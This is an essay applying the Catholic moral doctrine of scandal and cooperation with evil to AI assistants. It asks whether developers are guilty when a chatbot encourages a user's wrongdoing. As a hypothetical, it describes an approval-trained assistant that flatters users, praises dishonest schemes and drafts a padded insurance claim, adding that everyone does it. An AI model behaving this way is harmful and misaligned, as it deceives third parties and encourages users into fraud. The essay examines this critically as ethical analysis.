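# The Catholic sin of scandal and AI outputs that normalize wrongdoing

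## What Catholic teaching means by scandal

In Catholic moral theology, scandal is a word, deed or omission that gives another person an occasion of sin. A person can give scandal without taking part in the sin, gaining by it or even learning that it happened. The teaching goes back to a saying of Jesus about a millstone. It owes most of its precise form to Thomas Aquinas's thirteenth-century *The Summa Theologica* (1947 English edition), from which Catholic moralists still take their definitions. These moralists had human beings in mind, such as parents, teachers, employers and friends who give bad advice. Today AI assistants, which answer requests in conversation, sometimes praise a spiteful plan or casually explain how to cheat. Whether such replies give scandal depends on the exact terms of the definition and on which people are responsible for a machine's words.

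In Catholic theology, scandal concerns what a deed does to someone who sees it. In ordinary English, the word means a disgrace that gets into the news, and the concern is how the wrongdoer looks. Hibner (2018), in *Scandal*, calls this the "bad press" notion. A deed can horrify a witness without being scandal in the theological sense. For example, a man who blasphemes in front of a priest horrifies him without tempting him, and the *Catholic Encyclopedia*'s *Scandal* (1912) concludes that calling this scandalous is inaccurate. Gary Hartenburg, commenting on Aquinas in the Christian magazine Mere Orthodoxy, mentions a pious grandmother who says that short skirts scandalized her, but does not mean that they made her sin. Aquinas's word for her reaction is "offence", which is resentment against someone who sins, and a person may feel it without sinning himself. By the same reasoning, quiet advice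 that shocks nobody can be scandal in the full sense.

### The word and the millstone

The Greek *skandalon* seems to have begun as a trapper's term. Thayer's New Testament dictionary, found under LSJ's *σκάνδαλον*, gives its literal sense as the movable stick or trigger of a trap. The Liddell-Scott-Jones lexicon, in BBAW's *σκάνδαλον*, defines it as a snare laid for an enemy, with "stumbling-block" as a metaphor that developed from that sense. Aquinas, following the biblical scholar Jerome, used the image of the stumbling-block. Just as an obstacle on a path can dispose someone to fall, another person's words or conduct may do the same to someone on the "spiritual way". The doctrine covers both deliberate acts, like setting a trap, and careless ones, like leaving a stone in the road.

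In Matthew 18:6 Jesus says that anyone who causes one of "these little ones who believe in me" to sin would be better off at the bottom of the sea with a great millstone around his neck. The Greek verb, *skandalizein*, means "to cause to stumble". In its notes to *Matthew, Chapter 18*, the US bishops' conference (USCCB) thinks the little ones are more likely disciples, who have become like children in their dependence on God. Readers often take them to be actual children, since Jesus has just stood a child in front of the disciples. On the bishops' reading, the warning is mainly about whatever would weaken or destroy a disciple's faith. Moralists later extended it to sin of every kind.

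The next verse adds that such things must come, "but woe to the one through whom they come". The prediction does not excuse the person who gives scandal, a point the USCCB also makes. Aquinas gives several answers to the objection that nobody can avoid what must happen, and the plainest is about a doctor. A doctor who sees a man eating unsuitable food may say that he is bound to ruin his health, meaning that he will unless he changes his diet. In the same sense, scandals must come unless people change how they live.

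### Aquinas's definition

In the *Summa* (II-II, q. 43, a. 1), Aquinas defines scandal as "something less rightly done or said, that occasions another's spiritual downfall". He places it among the sins against charity, the love that wills a neighbour's good. He says deliberate scandal is opposed to fraternal correction, in which one person tries to bring another out of sin.

"Done or said" excludes whatever stays in the mind. An evil thought or wish may well be a sin, but Aquinas writes that it "lies hidden in the heart", so it cannot be an obstacle to anyone else.

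Omissions are a less obvious case, because the person has neither said nor done anything. In his general treatment of sin (New Advent translation), Aquinas explains that "word" and "deed" include what someone leaves unsaid or undone. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* adds that the omission must be of something one ought to do, so silence as such is not scandal. In *Living a Christian Life*, the American moral theologian Grisez (1993) gives the example of superiors who tempt the people under them to cheat by neglecting to supervise them. He holds that failing to stop a wrong gives scandal only where one has some authority over the wrongdoer. But in discussing the duty to admonish, he also observes that people often tell their associates about a sin they are considering, and that someone who hears no objection is likely to take the silence for approval.

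Aquinas uses "less rightly" to mean that the word or deed has something wrong with it, either because it is evil in itself or because it looks evil, like eating in an idol's temple. The phrase does not cover every act that could have been done better, since otherwise every good act except the best possible one would be a scandal. He requires a defect because an act that is right in every respect protects people against a fall, so if somebody falls anyway, the explanation lies with that person.

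Scandal is said to "occasion" another person's sin because only that person's own will can be a sufficient cause of it. What others say and do can only be an "imperfect cause", which inclines him towards sin without bringing it about. Aquinas names three ways this happens: injunction, inducement and example. Since the sinner chooses to sin in every case of scandal, "he made his own choice" is no defence against the charge.

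An act can be scandal even if it leads no one to sin. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia*, it is "essential and sufficient" that the act, in its circumstances, be of a nature to induce sin. Grisez instead defines scandal as a sinful or inappropriate act that the person acting foresees, "or should foresee", is likely to be an occasion of sin. The two tests differ little when someone commits a flagrant wrong in public. They differ more when the effect depends on who is listening, because the older test depends on the act and its circumstances, while Grisez's also depends on what a careful person would have expected.

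The last element, "spiritual downfall", means sin. According to the *Catholic Encyclopedia*, talking a friend out of extra prayers or more frequent communion is not scandal, because the friend would do nothing wrong by omitting them. The person must also be open to influence. Grisez says that nobody gives scandal to someone already fully determined to sin or entirely unlikely to. But he adds that sin is a matter of free choice, so in practice no one can know that another person's mind is completely made up. He also says that asking, advising or ordering someone to commit a particular sin they would not otherwise commit is always scandal, even if they were ready for it and have done similar things before.

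### Who gives it, who takes it, and who means it

Moralists call leading another person towards sin active scandal, and the other person's resulting sin passive scandal. The Franciscan ethicist Thomas Nairn illustrates both in *Just Because It Shocks Doesn't Make It Scandal* (2012), an article in the journal Health Progress. In his example, a well-known professor publishes a graduate student's paper as his own. The university administration knows but does nothing, because he is prominent and the affair is embarrassing. Several students who would never have thought of plagiarism then copy their final papers. The professor and the administration have given active scandal, the administration by omission, and the students' copying is passive scandal.

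Active and passive scandal can each occur without the other. If someone urges a colleague to falsify the accounts and the colleague refuses, there is active scandal but no passive scandal. Aquinas also describes the reverse, in which one man does something good and another sins by envying him for it, though the first man gave no real occasion for the sin.

Active scandal is direct when the person who gives it intends the other's sin, even if only as a means to something else. When a lawyer advises a client to commit perjury to win a case, Grisez counts this as direct scandal because the lawyer has chosen the client's lie as his means. Grisez also counts it as direct scandal when a corporation offers legislators campaign contributions to get an unjust tax advantage. The *Catholic Encyclopedia* uses the term "diabolical scandal" for the rarer case in which someone wants the other's sin for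 its own sake.

In indirect scandal, the person does not intend to lead anyone else into sin. Parents who lie on the telephone to get out of a dinner may not want the child who hears them to become a liar, but what they do still tends to teach lying. Grisez also includes parents who negligently fail to see this. The professor in Nairn's example gives indirect scandal as long as he keeps quiet and the students draw their own conclusions. Nairn thinks the scandal would become direct if the professor boasted that plagiarism is no big thing and that nothing happens to those who get caught. By Nairn's own definition that does not seem to follow, because a man can boast without wanting anyone to imitate him. Talk that makes a wrong look harmless often plainly encourages it, even when it is unclear whether the speaker intends to.

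Aquinas uses "directly" in two senses, which causes confusion. In article 1, a person leads another into sin directly if he intends to, or if he unintentionally does something that by its nature leads people into sin, such as sinning in public. In article 3, he does so directly only if he intends to, so someone who sins openly just to please himself gives scandal "accidentally". The inconsistency comes from Aquinas rather than his translators, since his Latin has *per se* and *per accidens* in both articles.

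| Act | In article 1 | In article 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A man urges a friend to steal | direct | direct |
| A man gets drunk in front of his children, thinking only of his own pleasure | direct | accidental |
| A man's generosity makes a neighbour envious | accidental | no active scandal, so the division does not apply |

The middle row is easy to misread because Aquinas uses "accidental" in two senses. In article 1, it means that the agent has given no scandal at all. The "accidental" scandal of article 3 is still a sin, because the agent has given scandal, though without aiming to. It just isn't a separate species of sin in the way that theft and murder are. A reader who confuses the two senses could conclude that unintended scandal is always innocent, which Aquinas denies. Modern moralists avoid the ambiguity by calling intended scandal "direct" and the rest "indirect".

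A further distinction applies when someone sins in response to an act that was good or at least harmless. Suppose the professor and the student had really written the paper together and said so in print. Another student hears a garbled version, believes the professor cheated, thinks he may do the same, and plagiarizes. Nairn calls this scandal of the weak, because it comes from ignorance or frailty. Now suppose the professor explains to the class what happened, and one student dismisses the explanation and plagiarizes anyway. This is pharisaical scandal, which comes from malice and is named after the Pharisees' reaction to the words of Christ. Nobody has to give up a good act to avoid pharisaical scandal, but the weak have some claim to consideration.

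### Grave and slight scandal

Catholic teaching divides sins into mortal and venial. Mortal sins are incompatible with charity and separate the sinner from God, while venial sins are lesser. A sin is mortal when the matter is grave and the person acts with enough reflection and full consent. In article 4, Aquinas shows that scandal can be mortal or venial.

He judges direct scandal first by what the giver intends. Trying to lead someone into mortal sin is itself a mortal sin. Trying to lead someone into venial sin is venial, unless the means chosen is itself a mortal sin. When the scandal is unintended, a slight indiscretion may be only a venial sin. It becomes mortal if the act was a mortal sin anyway, or if the person cares so little for his neighbour's spiritual welfare that he won't protect it by giving up what he wants to do. Because of that contempt, even a small wrong, or an act that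 only looks wrong, can be a grave sin.

Grisez is more lenient toward the thoughtless. Many people who lead others astray are so intent on what they want that they never consider the moral harm, though they should. Their sin may be venial, even in grave matter, because they did not reflect on it, but the harm to the other person is just as great.

The *Catechism of the Catholic Church*, the official summary of doctrine, defines scandal in paragraph 2284 as "an attitude or behavior which leads another to do evil". According to the same paragraph, whoever gives scandal becomes his neighbour's tempter, damages virtue and integrity, and may even draw the other into spiritual death. Scandal is a grave offence if someone, by deed or omission, deliberately leads another into a grave offence.

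Two words in that paragraph seem to conflict with Aquinas. An attitude can influence others only when it shows, for example in a tone of voice or in what a person treats as a joke, so "attitude" does not bring back the hidden thoughts that Aquinas excludes. "Deliberately" looks stricter than his article 4, where contempt for a neighbour's welfare is enough to make scandal grave, even without a plan to corrupt him. But the paragraph gives one condition under which scandal is grave without excluding others. The paragraphs after it add the authority of the person who gives scandal, the weakness of the person who takes it, and the influence of institutions and public opinion.

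### How an AI assistant is made

An AI assistant runs on a language model, a program that produces text after learning patterns from a very large amount of existing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, describes how developers build one. They first collect examples from across the internet, then clean the collection and filter out some of the harmful material. What remains is still largely what people have written, including their excuses and bad advice.

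In pre-training, the developer runs this text through a neural network, a large web of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is called a weight. A language model is trained, roughly, to predict the next piece of a text, and when the prediction is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a "base model", which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

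In post-training, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as good answers to typical requests. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely and the others less likely. This moves the model towards what people approve of when they see it, which is not necessarily what is good for them.

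The model is only one component of a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines models with a chat window, web access and other software. A product may also include filters that block harmful requests or replies. The company that trains the model is the developer, and the company that offers the product to users is the deployer. One firm may be both, but a shop or a bank can also build its own customer-service chatbot on another company's model.

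The model generates its reply to a user's request from its trained weights, and usually no employee of either company reads the reply before the user does. The companies control replies in general, through the training data, the feedback, the product's instructions and filters, and the changes they make after release. Developers often study how people use the system and what they complain about, then train the model further without repeating all of pre-training.

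## How leading someone into wrong differs from helping them do it

Catholic moralists distinguish scandal, which leads someone into a sin, from cooperation with evil, which helps someone commit one. Suppose a burst pipe soaks a woman's carpet, and she asks an AI assistant to write an insurance claim that also includes a television the water never reached. An assistant that writes the letter cooperates in a fraud she has already thought of. But she hasn't sent the claim yet, and the assistant's reply may affect whether she does, so scandal is relevant too.

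### Occasion and cause

Only the woman's own will can make her sin, so even a reply that urges her on can at most contribute to the fraud. If a program sent the false claim from her account without her knowledge, it would cause the insurer's loss, but she would not have sinned and nobody would have led her into sin.

Aquinas considers the objection that the definition of scandal should not include the word "occasion", because an occasion is an accidental cause, connected with its effect only by coincidence, and a definition should leave coincidences out. He replies that an occasion is "an imperfect, and not always an accidental cause". Bad advice, for example, does not guarantee a sin, but a sin that follows from it is hardly a coincidence.

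The other objection is that anything can become an occasion of sin, so every word and deed would be scandal. Aquinas answers that if an act is neither meant to lead someone into sin nor tends to do so, a person who sins because of it takes an occasion that nobody gave him. His example comes from Paul's letter to the Romans, where God's own commandment becomes an occasion of sin. Similarly, an honest explanation of how insurers assess claims would not be scandal, even if it gave the woman the idea of padding hers. A tip that insurers never check televisions would be different, because, given her request, it has no obvious use except to pad the claim.

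The Catholic Encyclopedia calls the person who gives scandal a "moral cause" of the sin, as opposed to a physical one. In the strict sense, this means he orders, requests or advises the sin, while in the broad sense he influences it without taking a direct part, for instance by committing the same sin in front of the other person. If the woman had asked only about the carpet and the assistant had proposed adding the television, its advice would be scandal in the strict sense. A funny story about other people's padded claims would be scandal in the broad sense at most.

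### Scandal when nobody falls

If the woman reads an encouraging reply but decides against the plan and claims only for the carpet, whoever encouraged her has still given scandal. Aquinas reasons that love of neighbour obliges everyone to care about other people's spiritual welfare, so a person who knowingly endangers it acts against that love whatever happens next.

She might also leave the false letter in her drafts folder overnight, half meaning to send it. She would then have taken some scandal without committing the fraud. Aquinas distinguishes a stumble from a fall, and he thinks even a stumble holds a person back and is at least a venial sin.

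A critic of AI assistants therefore has to show that replies of this kind tend to lead people toward fraud. He does not have to find a user who went on to commit it, and finding one would not prove his case, since she might have taken a good reply as an occasion for wrongdoing.

### Cooperation with evil

In *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing*, an appendix to a later volume of his moral theology, Grisez uses "cooperator" for someone who becomes involved in a wrong that another person has begun. Someone who instigates the wrong gives scandal instead. The term also excludes people who commit a wrong together, like a gang robbing a bank. A cooperator's act is more or less separate from the wrong and usually seems acceptable in itself. For example, grocers cooperate in this sense with gluttony, and letter carriers with the use of pornography.

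Grisez takes his main distinction from Alphonsus Liguori, an eighteenth-century Italian moralist. Formal cooperation "concurs in the bad will of the other" and is always a sin. Material cooperation contributes only to the bad action, and a good enough reason can justify it. Grisez imagines two police officers whose job is to keep anti-abortion campaigners away from women approaching a clinic. One has invested in the clinic and wants the abortions to go ahead. The other opposes abortion and does the job only because she is afraid of losing it. They do the same work, but only the investor cooperates formally.

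A person can cooperate formally in something she hates. In another of Grisez's cases, the manager of a staffing agency wants a contract with a company that expects "hostesses" to provide sexual services. She finds this repugnant, so she arranges for an escort service to supply the women and only passes on its bills. Grisez still counts this as formal cooperation, because the manager needs the escort service to do its part and therefore intends it to.

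Grisez's example of a secretary is the closest to the insurance letter. At first she types letters that she knows contain some lies, and corrects the grammar. He thinks this may be acceptable material cooperation. If she then suggests a change that makes a lie more believable, she has begun to cooperate formally. Later her employer may have her draft deceptive letters, and then she "must intend to lie". People can likewise ask an AI assistant to correct the spelling of a false claim, make it more convincing, or write it from scratch. By Grisez's reasoning, a human who did either of the last two for the woman would share her bad intention.

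### Where the two overlap

Grisez distinguishes scandal from cooperation by who started the wrong, but Catholic teaching does not always follow this boundary. Paragraph 1868 of the Catechism says that we share responsibility for other people's sins when we cooperate in them, including by "ordering, advising, praising, or approving them". A man who orders a theft has instigated it, so Grisez would call this scandal, while the Catechism counts it as cooperation. The Catholic Encyclopedia notes that some moralists also call ordering, requesting and advising a sin "co-operation in a broad sense".

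Grisez's own examples also blur the distinction between scandal and cooperation. In *Living a Christian Life*, one of his formal cooperators is a misguided counselor who encourages someone to commit embarrassing sins, imagining this will help the person grow spiritually, which looks like scandal by advice. The later appendix amends some details of his earlier account, which may explain the discrepancy.

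The Catechism combines scandal and cooperation most plainly in paragraph 2291, on illegal drugs. It calls making and trafficking drugs "scandalous practices", and also "direct co-operation in evil" because they encourage people to do something gravely wrong. Encouragement would normally suggest scandal, but here it is the reason given for cooperation. A dealer plausibly does both, since he supplies people who already want the drug and makes it easier for others to start.

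Even so, the distinction matters in practice. If the woman had really made up her mind, nobody could lead her into the fraud, though they could still help her commit it. And whoever encouraged her has given scandal even if she never sends the letter and there is no fraud to help with.

Helping with the fraud wrongs the insurer, whereas scandal wrongs the woman herself by putting her soul at risk. This difference affects who must repay the insurer. The Catholic Encyclopedia holds that direct scandal offends against charity and also against the virtue the other person is led to violate, which here is justice. Alphonsus thought the same of indirect scandal. The encyclopedia disagrees, arguing that anyone who indirectly occasioned an injustice would then owe restitution, which no moralist maintains. On the encyclopedia's view, a man whose careless talk led the woman to cheat would have sinned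 against her but would not have to repay the insurer.

### Four replies to the same request

Suppose a human clerk at a letter-writing service answers the woman, which sets aside the separate question of whether a machine can intend or sin. Here are four replies the clerk might give, judged by the definitions above.

| Reply | Scandal? | Cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Writes the false claim and cheerfully adds that everyone does this | Yes | Yes, formal |
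| Writes the false claim with a warning that it is fraud | Probably | Yes, formal |
| Calls the plan clever but writes nothing | Yes | Only in the broad sense of Catechism 1868 |
| Leaves out the television and writes an honest claim | No | No, or at most remote and material |

The cheerful clerk cooperated in the woman's fraud, and he may also have given scandal even though the fraud was her idea, since a person can be led into a sin she was already inclined to commit. People often ask for help with a plan before they have settled on it. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez lists several ways of occasioning a sin besides advice, including removing an impediment and supplying material. The clerk's draft removes an impediment if the woman has held back because she can't write a convincing letter, and his remark that everyone does it may remove her unease if that is what has held her back.

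How much a warning helps depends partly on its content. If the clerk says "They may find out and cancel your policy," he appeals to her interests and might only make her more careful. If he says "This is a lie, and the money isn't yours," he tells her why the plan is wrong, as a friend should. But he still writes the false claim. Like the manager of the staffing agency, he disapproves of what he is helping with, but that does not make his cooperation material.

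It is harder to say whether the warned draft is also scandal. Grisez observes in *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* that when "good" people cooperate, they reassure the wrongdoer. A clerk who objects and then complies may make the objection look like a formality. But a serious warning might dissuade a woman who would otherwise have written the letter herself. That is a reason for "probably" in the table, but only under scandal, because the clerk has written a lie for her to use whatever effect the warning has.

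If the clerk praises the fraud but provides no letter, the praise gives her nothing to send. It is scandal because it encourages her, and calling it cooperation as well adds little. Paragraph 1868 of the Catechism matters more if she had already decided to commit the fraud. The praise could not then lead her into it, but the clerk would still share responsibility for approving of it.

The honest letter has nothing wrong with it. If the woman adds the television before sending it, she has taken an occasion that the clerk did not give. His draft may have made the fraud a little easier, but only in the way that a grocer's food helps a glutton. If the refusal annoys her, Aquinas would call that offence rather than scandal. The clerk could also begin by asking whether the water reached the television. Grisez recommends admonishing people with questions, because questions make them reflect and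 do not presume guilt.

The same reply can affect people other than the one who asked for it. Grisez gives the example of medical residents who cooperate materially in procedures they think immoral, because refusing would end their careers. Their cooperation might be excusable, but colleagues who would lose little by refusing may follow their example. The residents would then be cooperating with the people who carry out the procedures and giving scandal to their colleagues.

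### The argument in five premises

The case for saying that AI outputs can give scandal may be put as follows.

1. The output is wrong in itself or looks wrong.
2. It is of a kind to lead users to act in a certain way.
3. Acting in that way is a sin.
4. Some human being answers for the output.
5. No sufficient reason excuses it.

If all five are true of an output, the human being who answers for it has given scandal.

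The first three premises restate Aquinas's definition. The fourth is necessary because scandal is a sin, and only someone who could have chosen otherwise can sin. A human clerk clearly meets this condition, but perhaps nobody read the assistant's reply before the woman did.

The fifth premise allows for exceptions, but it matters in fewer cases than it seems to. In *Living a Christian Life*, Grisez lets a good reason excuse the risk of occasioning another's sin only when the act is otherwise acceptable, so a good reason cannot excuse scandal given by an act that is already wrong. The Catholic Encyclopedia also allows a sufficient reason to excuse an act that is evil only in appearance. The fifth premise is therefore automatically true of the cheerful false claim, which is a lie. If a novelist had asked for the same letter for a character to send, the premise would need arguing, because that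 letter only looks like a fraud.

The argument has no premise about intention, so it can apply to a company that wants satisfied customers and has no wish to make them dishonest. If someone at the company did intend for users to sin, the scandal would be direct.

Someone could reject the argument at any of its five points, but the second premise depends most on evidence about how people behave. A cheerful draft plausibly leads more people to cheat than an honest one does, but experiments would have to show how many more. Even if it led no more people to cheat, writing the false claim would still be wrong because it would be formal cooperation.

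### What writers on AI have said

No Catholic writer seems to have explicitly and at length applied the doctrine of scandal to chatbots. Several have argued for something close to one of the premises, usually while making a different point.

Christopher Reilly comes closest to the second premise in *AI May Encourage Sin*, a post adapted from his book on the subject. He argues that AI "generally and significantly encourages a sinful disposition", by which he means acedia, or spiritual sloth, which Aquinas defined as sorrow about a divine good. In Reilly's account, people who treat chatbots as persons come to think that intelligence is only calculation and prediction. Since machines are better at both, people may then lose hope in their own God-given place in the world. Reilly does not call this scandal. He writes about the technology's general effect on character, so he does not have to identify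 a particular output that is wrong.

Patheos' *AI and Sin* argues against Reilly that "AI does not establish acedia" but gives a person who is already slothful a specific way to express it. This is a good objection to calling AI the cause of the vice, but a weaker one to a charge of scandal, which requires only an occasion of sin. That charge is doubtful when a lazy student would have copied from a friend anyway, but not when the student cheats only because a chatbot offers to write the essay.

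The Vatican's January 2025 note on artificial intelligence, *Antiqua et Nova*, supports the fourth premise. It teaches that human beings, not machines, make moral decisions, according to USCCB's *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*. Reilly agrees that only human beings can bear moral responsibility. Neither point settles which human being is responsible for a given AI reply.

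In the doctrine of scandal, the person who gives scandal and the person who takes it commit separate sins, so the user's guilt doesn't reduce anyone else's. Michael Pakaluk, an Aristotle scholar at the Catholic University of America, writes that when someone takes a chatbot for a real mind, "the ethical lapse is entirely in the human user", but he is discussing that mistake, not bad advice.

The *Journal of Moral Theology* has published work on AI with a research group at the Vatican's Centre for Digital Culture. *Reclaiming Human Agency in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Scherz and Green, 2025) has chapters on responsible agency, whether an AI can be a true agent, and nudging, manipulation and addiction, but none on scandal. In the preface, Bishop Paul Tighe presents the main danger as a loss of human freedom. That concern is partly different from scandal, which presupposes a user who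 is still free enough to sin. The more completely a chatbot manipulated the woman into making the false claim, the less responsible she would be for the sin.

Catholic Moral Theology's *Are Chatbots Like War?* judges chatbots by criteria adapted from those for a just war, rather than by scandal or cooperation. It presumes against using chatbots but allows exceptions when the use is a last resort, has a just cause and a right intention, and results in no graver evil. It always forbids certain uses, including deception, so it would rule out the insurance letter. Its criteria are mainly for a person deciding whether to use a chatbot, whereas scandal is a charge against whoever supplies the reply.

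In Catholic News Agency's *AI companions pose risks of isolation, psychosis, priest warns*, Father Michael Baggot, a bioethicist in Rome, is mainly concerned with mental health. Isolation and psychosis are serious harms but not sins, so an AI companion would not give scandal just by causing them.

An essay in The Melbourne Anglican (2025) gives a reason to expect bad outputs from AI. It argues that training on human writing "reflects our fallen nature", and that reinforcement learning then rewards whatever conforms to human desire. This gives the first premise some support, and perhaps the second, since people may be readier to act on replies that suit their wishes. But the essay also argues that training on explicit ethical rules will falter, because sinful people wrote the rules. That reasoning applies to everything people write, so it can't distinguish a bad letter from an honest one,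 as the doctrine of scandal requires.

Secular research has focused more on helping people do wrong than on leading them into it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) cites Köbis and colleagues, who emphasize that an AI partner or delegate lets people profit from unethical behaviour while keeping their distance from it. The woman could tell herself that the assistant wrote the lie. The paper's own model holds each person's moral preferences fixed during an interaction and tracks how the mix of people in a population changes over time. It therefore cannot show whether an AI makes any particular person more willing to do wrong, which is what the second premise asserts.

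## Who is guilty when a machine produces the words

Suppose an AI assistant writes the false claim for the woman with the soaked carpet and adds that everyone pads a claim. A clerk who wrote this would be guilty of scandal. But nobody at the company that runs the assistant saw her request or the reply. The fourth premise, that some human is responsible for the output, fails if the machine alone is responsible or if nobody is.

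### Whether a machine can sin

Catholic teaching denies that a machine can be responsible. In paragraph 99 of *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal teaching letter) on AI, Leo XIV (2026) writes that AI systems have no moral conscience, since they do not judge good and evil or "bear responsibility for consequences". They may imitate empathy, but they do not understand what they produce. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* likewise reserves moral decisions for human beings, because a moral agent must decide freely and accept the consequences. It quotes Pope Francis, who said that a machine makes a "technical choice" from fixed criteria or statistics, while human beings can also decide in their hearts.

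Scandal is a sin, so on this view a model cannot commit it, but the model can be an occasion of sin. The Catholic Encyclopedia's *Occasions of Sin* defines occasions as external circumstances, "whether of things or persons", that entice someone to sin. A bottle in the cupboard can be an occasion for a heavy drinker. A machine's words can tempt people too. In experiments, dishonest advice swayed people about equally whether they thought a human or an AI had written it.

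Some occasions of sin arise without anyone causing them. An empty street may tempt a thief, though no one did wrong by leaving it empty. Scandal requires a person whose own act created the occasion, such as a pub landlord who keeps serving drunk customers.

Not everyone accepts the Church's view of machines. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that what makes something a mind is what it does, whatever it is made of. A functionalist could point out that an assistant may recognize the woman's claim as false, weigh her wishes against a rule about honesty, refuse, and explain why. If people object to a reply, further training can change its later answers. People look for much the same abilities when they hold a clerk responsible. If an assistant has them and writes the lie anyway, the functionalist may conclude that it has done wrong as an agent.

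Scherz and Green give two main arguments against ascribing human agency to AI. One is that humans deliberate about which ends to pursue, while an AI only finds means to ends its developers set. The other is that an AI has no inner life, so its words mean nothing to it. They cite the philosopher John Searle, who imagined a man in a sealed room answering questions in Chinese by looking up the characters in a book. People outside would think he understood Chinese, though he could not read it.

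The argument about ends is the weaker of the two. Scherz and Green write that an AI cannot refuse a task that its programmers gave it, but assistants often refuse what users ask. Developers trained them to refuse, but parents also train their children to refuse things, and a functionalist will ask why only the child's refusal counts as a choice. The argument about understanding is stronger, at least for scandal. Only someone who can grasp what a sin is can be guilty of leading another person into one, so a system that understands nothing cannot be guilty of scandal.

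If a functionalist persuaded the Church that an assistant was a moral agent, the assistant would be guilty too, but its guilt would not remove anyone else's, including the company's. Its developer would resemble the superiors in Grisez's example, who tempt people to cheat by failing to supervise them. The assistant could also give direct scandal by intending a user's sin when no human intended it. A developer who trained an assistant to lie might also be giving scandal to the assistant.

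Whether an AI is conscious is a separate question from whether it can be guilty. In Catholic World Report's *AI “Consciousness” and the Loss of the Human Person* (2026), David Delaney criticizes Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for giving weight to Claude's own interests in training while unsure whether it is conscious. He fears that people will end up serving the machine. Even if he is wrong and Claude can suffer, that would not show that Claude can sin, since dogs can suffer and nobody thinks they can sin.

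The Vatican writes that "full moral causality" belongs only to personal agents. The word "full" might leave room for a lesser kind in machines, but the Vatican does not describe one. It concludes that people need to work out which humans are responsible.

### The developer

Few developers want their users to sin, but some products depend on it. Suppose a firm sells students an assistant that writes essays for them to hand in as their own. The firm makes money only if they cheat. Like the lawyer in Grisez's example who advises perjury to win a case, the firm intends the sin as a means, so the scandal is direct.

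A more ordinary company wants people to keep using its product. Suppose it trains its assistant on users' approval, and tests then show that the assistant has begun to praise dishonest schemes. A stricter version does better on honesty but loses customers in trials. The executives read both results and release the flattering version.

These executives do not intend the woman's fraud. They would earn just as much if she enjoyed the conversation but claimed only for the carpet. The scandal is therefore indirect. In article 3, Aquinas describes someone who does not mean to cause another's downfall "but merely to satisfy his own will", and a company that wants only growth fits this description well.

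The description identifies only the kind of sin, so it does not by itself excuse the executives. The sin's gravity depends on contempt for a neighbour's spiritual welfare, which can make even unintended scandal mortal. The executives knew what the assistant was doing and had a better version available. In Aquinas's account, contempt lies in refusing to give something up for a neighbour's sake, so they could have shown it without feeling any contempt for their users. Each executive's degree of guilt would still depend on how serious the wrongs were and how clearly the tests had shown them.

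Scherz and Green observe that AI lets companies quickly test different ways of influencing people and fit them to each user, often to increase engagement. This also makes it harder for companies to plead ignorance, since a company that measures which replies keep people talking could measure which ones encourage them to cheat.

The wish for engagement does not prove scandal without the first premise, that the replies are wrong or look wrong. In Aquinas's account, a person gives scandal through an "inordinate" word or deed, and wanting customers is not inordinate. A company might keep them by giving honest help.

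If a company's AI leads people to do wrong, the lack of a bad intention does not clear the company. In paragraph 2287 of the Catechism, the Holy See teaches that anyone who uses his power in a way that leads others to do wrong is guilty of scandal and responsible for the evil he "directly or indirectly" encouraged. The paragraph before it gives business leaders whose rules encourage fraud as an example of people guilty of scandal.

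### The sentence nobody foresaw

A developer may object that nobody at the company wrote "everyone pads a claim" or knew that the assistant would produce it. Paragraph 98 of the encyclical gives this objection some support. Leo XIV writes that current AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers do not design every detail but create a framework within which the intelligence "grows". He adds that even developers have a limited understanding of how the systems work. If scandal is something a person says or does, the developer can question whether anyone said this sentence.

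No human being wrote the words, but people at the company chose the training data, decided which answers to reward and released the product, and they could be guilty for those acts. Leo XIV returns to cultivation in paragraph 111, where he asks developers to make sure that what they cultivate is "a genuine good". Evidently he does not think developers are excused because their systems are grown. They do not shape each output, but they can know that they have released a dangerous system to vulnerable people.

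Developers can also foresee a kind of reply without foreseeing the exact words. Scherz and Green mention a comparison with dice that Jesuits made in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Nobody can predict one roll, but the results of a great many rolls are predictable. The Jesuits were explaining how people can be predictable as a group while each of them chooses freely. Similarly, if tests show that an assistant encourages one dishonest request in fifty, the company cannot tell which user will get such a reply, but it can be nearly certain that many will.

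Sometimes a company does not foresee the harm. Aquinas considers unforeseen harm elsewhere in the *Summa*, in the article *Whether sin is aggravated by reason of its causing more harm?* The last column of this table applies his distinctions to AI.

| Harm from a sin | Example in the *Summa* | Effect on the sin | Possible case in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreseen and intended | A murderer or a thief | Makes it worse directly | A firm profits only if students cheat |
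| Foreseen but not intended | A man on his way to commit fornication tramples crops by taking a short cut | Makes it worse indirectly, because he wants the sin enough to accept the damage | A firm releases a flattering assistant after reading the tests |
| Not foreseen or intended, but follows directly | A notorious fornicator scandalizes many people | Makes it worse directly | A firm rewards agreement regardless of truth and never considers what users will ask |
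| Not foreseen or intended, and follows only by accident | None for harm to others | Does not make it worse directly, but he answers for his neglect if the act was unlawful | A carefully tested assistant gives a bizarre reply that nobody could have expected |

The notorious fornicator is the most awkward example for the developer. Scandal makes the fornicator's sin worse even if he never thought about it, because the harm follows from the kind of act he was committing. But he was already sinning, so the comparison holds only if the developer was also doing something wrong. A firm that rewarded its assistant for agreeing with users regardless of the truth probably was. A firm that had trained and tested its assistant carefully would have a good defence, at least until complaints arrived.

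The developer may also argue that the assistant is a neutral tool and that the woman supplied the bad purpose. In paragraph 104, Leo XIV rejects the idea that AI is neutral, because a technical tool reflects choices about what to measure, ignore and optimize. He is discussing systems that treat some lives as less worthy or exclude people without appeal, but his reason also applies to chatbots, since a developer who optimizes for approval has chosen approval over something else, such as honesty. In paragraph 100, which concerns personal use, he adds that AI's answers reflect the cultural assumptions of the people who designed and trained it.

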